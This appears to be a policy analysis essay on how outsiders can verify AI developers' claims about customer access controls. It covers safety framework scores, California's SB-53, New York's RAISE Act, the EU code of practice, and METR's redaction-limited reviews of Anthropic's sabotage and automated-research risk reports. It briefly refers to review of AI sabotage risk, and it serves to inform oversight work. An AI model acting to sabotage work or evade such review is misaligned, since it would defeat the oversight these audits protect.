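| Google DeepMind | A possible part of a safety case | Safety case judged adequate | Red-team tests of mitigations |

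A verbal judgement can still be correct, and it avoids the false precision of a guessed percentage. But an outside analyst can't calculate a reduction in risk from the phrase "sufficiently minimized". The analyst has to find a number elsewhere or give these companies' access checks no credit in the risk estimate.

### What outside scores measure

Several organisations grade the companies' safety work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and hardly any company had set a quantitative limit on the risk it would tolerate.

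Stelling and colleagues scored what each company's framework commits it to do, so a score of 35 percent doesn't mean that the company's controls remove 35 percent of the risk. A company with excellent access checks could score badly because it had written little down. Another could score well by promising to measure its checks, even if it then found that they don't work. The missing risk limits also matter, because without a limit nobody can work out how effective an access check needs to be.

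METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has compared policies of the same kind without scoring them. It lists the elements they share, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and safeguards on deployment. The comparison helps readers find commitments that a policy lacks, but it doesn't show whether developers have kept the ones they made.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies more broadly, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so weak safety practice isn't confined to one region. Its reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. An analyst who had credited the bans in a risk estimate would have had to remove that credit, however well the companies had enforced them.

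### What the law requires

Williams and Freund observe that the companies' voluntary frameworks came before the laws and influenced them. This may be one reason the laws more often require developers to explain their mitigations than to report a measured effect.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they apply mitigations, how they review before deployment whether those mitigations are adequate, and how they use third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations of catastrophic risks". The law doesn't specify a test or a pass mark, or require an independent audit. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.

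SB-53 has two provisions that could make a published credit more trustworthy. The first prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The second lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a developer claimed that its identity check stopped 90 percent of attackers, investigators could later ask for the records behind the claim.

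New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law. It requires developers to publish a framework and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it doesn't require them to put a number on how much their controls reduce risk, or to undergo a general outside audit.

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, although the estimate may be qualitative. Their safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure, and the code lists limiting access to vetted users among its examples of safeguards. Signatories must also assess whether a safeguard works as planned, how people could get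 around it and whether its effectiveness is likely to change.

| Rule | A number for each control's effect? | Tests of mitigations? | An outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No | Yes, including ways around them | External model evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB-53 | No | The developer describes its own approach | No audit, but the developer must disclose the role of outside evaluators |
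| New York's RAISE Act | No | Similar to SB-53 | No general audit |

The code's external evaluators test the model, and they can measure how well it resists jailbreaks without looking at how the company approves customers. An external evaluation therefore shouldn't count as evidence for an access check unless it included test applications or approval records. The European Commission's AI Office has broader powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models, including by demanding information and evaluating a model itself.

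OpenAI has announced support for two California bills that could add auditing rules: SB 813, on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Standards would help most if they required auditors to check both documents and the effects of controls.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's work with Anthropic is the best public example of an outsider checking a developer's risk claims. It concerns sabotage by AI systems and the automation of AI research, not misuse by customers, so it doesn't validate any access check. But it shows how much a reviewer can check with confidential access.

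For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted copy of the report and other materials. It found the evidence generally clear, though further analysis would help in some places. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

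That section contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public. A report without redactions can still be impossible to check, because a company can leave out its vetting data instead of redacting it.

In November, METR published the results of about 11 weeks of much deeper access. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR could make this comparison because it had read both the public and private versions, but it couldn't show readers much of its evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's admission that some findings "that most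 informed our conclusions about risk were redacted".

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's account of the terms in German. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had occurred and state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

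Redaction doesn't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. With such a statement, readers know whether they have seen most of the case or only its outline.

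Anthropic told the office of Representative Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented three incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Casar's office replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. The claim may well be true, but analysts should treat it as an untested prediction in risk estimates until someone independent has seen the logs.

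### Records an auditor would need

To check the credit for an access procedure, an auditor would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would show | How a headline figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test applications and their outcomes | The false-acceptance rate, or share of impostors approved | Easy tests make the rate look low |
| Compromised, sold and shared accounts | How many attackers bypass the check | Only accounts that someone noticed appear |
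| Times of first misuse, detection and closure | How long an attacker can work | Undetected cases drop out of the average |
| Exceptions granted, with reasons | How many people face weaker safeguards | A small group can carry much of the risk |
| Refused and banned users who return | Whether exclusion lasts | The developer misses people with new identities |
| Share of traffic that each safeguard covers | Whether the control was running | Tests on the main product miss other routes |

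Suppose attackers take over 100 accounts. Staff catch 60 of them after an average of two days, and the other 40 are still active after 90 days. The developer could truthfully report an average detection time of two days for the cases it detected, but the average exposure across all 100 accounts is at least 37 days. Planted test accounts and outside tips could help an auditor find the cases staff missed.

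Risk estimates also need to account carefully for users who are exempt from filters. Suppose a model has a million ordinary users behind a filter that stops 95 percent of harmful attempts, and 10,000 exempt users with no filter. If vetting makes no difference and both groups attempt harm at the same rate, the exempt users are about 1 percent of the total but account for a sixth of the harmful attempts that get through. Anthropic's exemption counts are therefore among the most useful figures it publishes. To use them to credit access controls in a risk estimate, an auditor would also need to know how many exempt accounts attackers had misused or stolen.

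The last row of the table covers gaps like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. To fill it in, the auditor needs a list of every route to the model. The safety team may not know about all of them, so the list also needs to draw on network and billing records.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic gives four main reasons for redacting a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. All four can apply to an access procedure. If a developer published the warning signs its reviewers look for, impostors could avoid them. Application files contain passports and details of unpublished research.

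These reasons justify hiding methods and names much more than hiding totals. An attacker who learns that reviewers approved two of 61 test impostors doesn't learn how those two succeeded. A very bad result is an exception because it could attract attackers to the weakest developer. That developer could, however, fix the check before publishing the old result.

The commercial argument is also weaker here than it was for the redactions in METR's November assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended those redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason to withhold research methods, but knowing a false-acceptance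 rate wouldn't help a competitor train a better model.

Developers also have a self-interested reason for secrecy. A company that publishes its failures looks worse than one that stays silent, and Anthropic received critical coverage for disclosing its contractor gap. A rule that required every developer to report the same figures would remove much of this disadvantage. The rule would also need common definitions, because otherwise a company could lower its false-acceptance rate by testing its reviewers with impostors who are easier to spot.

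### Confidential audit

In a confidential audit, the auditor sees the full records but publishes only conclusions and limited supporting figures. For an access procedure, it could work like this:

1. The auditor chooses the period and draws the sample of applications, exceptions and closed accounts, so the developer can't select its best cases.
2. The auditor submits its own test applications without warning the reviewers.
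3. The developer may ask to redact names, methods and security details, but not the conclusion.
4. The auditor publishes the range of credit that the evidence supports, the routes it didn't test, and whether the redactions hide anything important.

The published finding might be that the check stops at least 80 percent of applicants who use false identities, and that nobody has tested it against stolen accounts. A regulator could use that figure without learning how the reviewers recognise a forgery.

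The auditor's independence matters as much as its access. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it free access to models and usage credits. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewing organisations with a financial interest in the company. Reviewers also need approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish their concerns.

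So far the policy has left large gaps in external review. It requires a full external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic could therefore have redacted its whole vetting process without triggering a review, as long as its models stayed below that threshold, which is unrelated to vetting. The Trust could have requested a review anyway, but had not done so for the August report. An annual third-party review checks whether Anthropic follows its policy's main procedures, but excludes "substantive outcomes", such as whether a safeguard works.

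Outside reviewers may soon be able to examine the vetting of exempt users, if Anthropic includes the data in its next risk report. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expects from future models. If it applies the same judgement to the risk report and redacts that report significantly, outside reviewers will have to see every section, including the one on biological weapons.

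Internal review is a poor substitute for independent review. Anthropic shares its unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. It also had one of its own models review the August report. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and criticised the complete redaction of an important incident. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the criticism, but neither its staff nor its model is independent of the company.

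An audit creates its own access risk. After incidents on outside testers' systems, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to commit to security practices. An auditor of an access procedure can avoid most of this risk, because checking who got an account requires application records and logs rather than an unfiltered model.

Readers would still have to trust the auditor. A second auditor could reduce their reliance on the first by repeating part of the work on a different sample, and the developer could publish older figures once they no longer help attackers. Both steps would be a small burden compared with the value of a large credit. If a developer wants a regulator to accept that its access checks remove most of the uplift but won't let any independent person see the evidence, the regulator should leave the credit out of the estimate.
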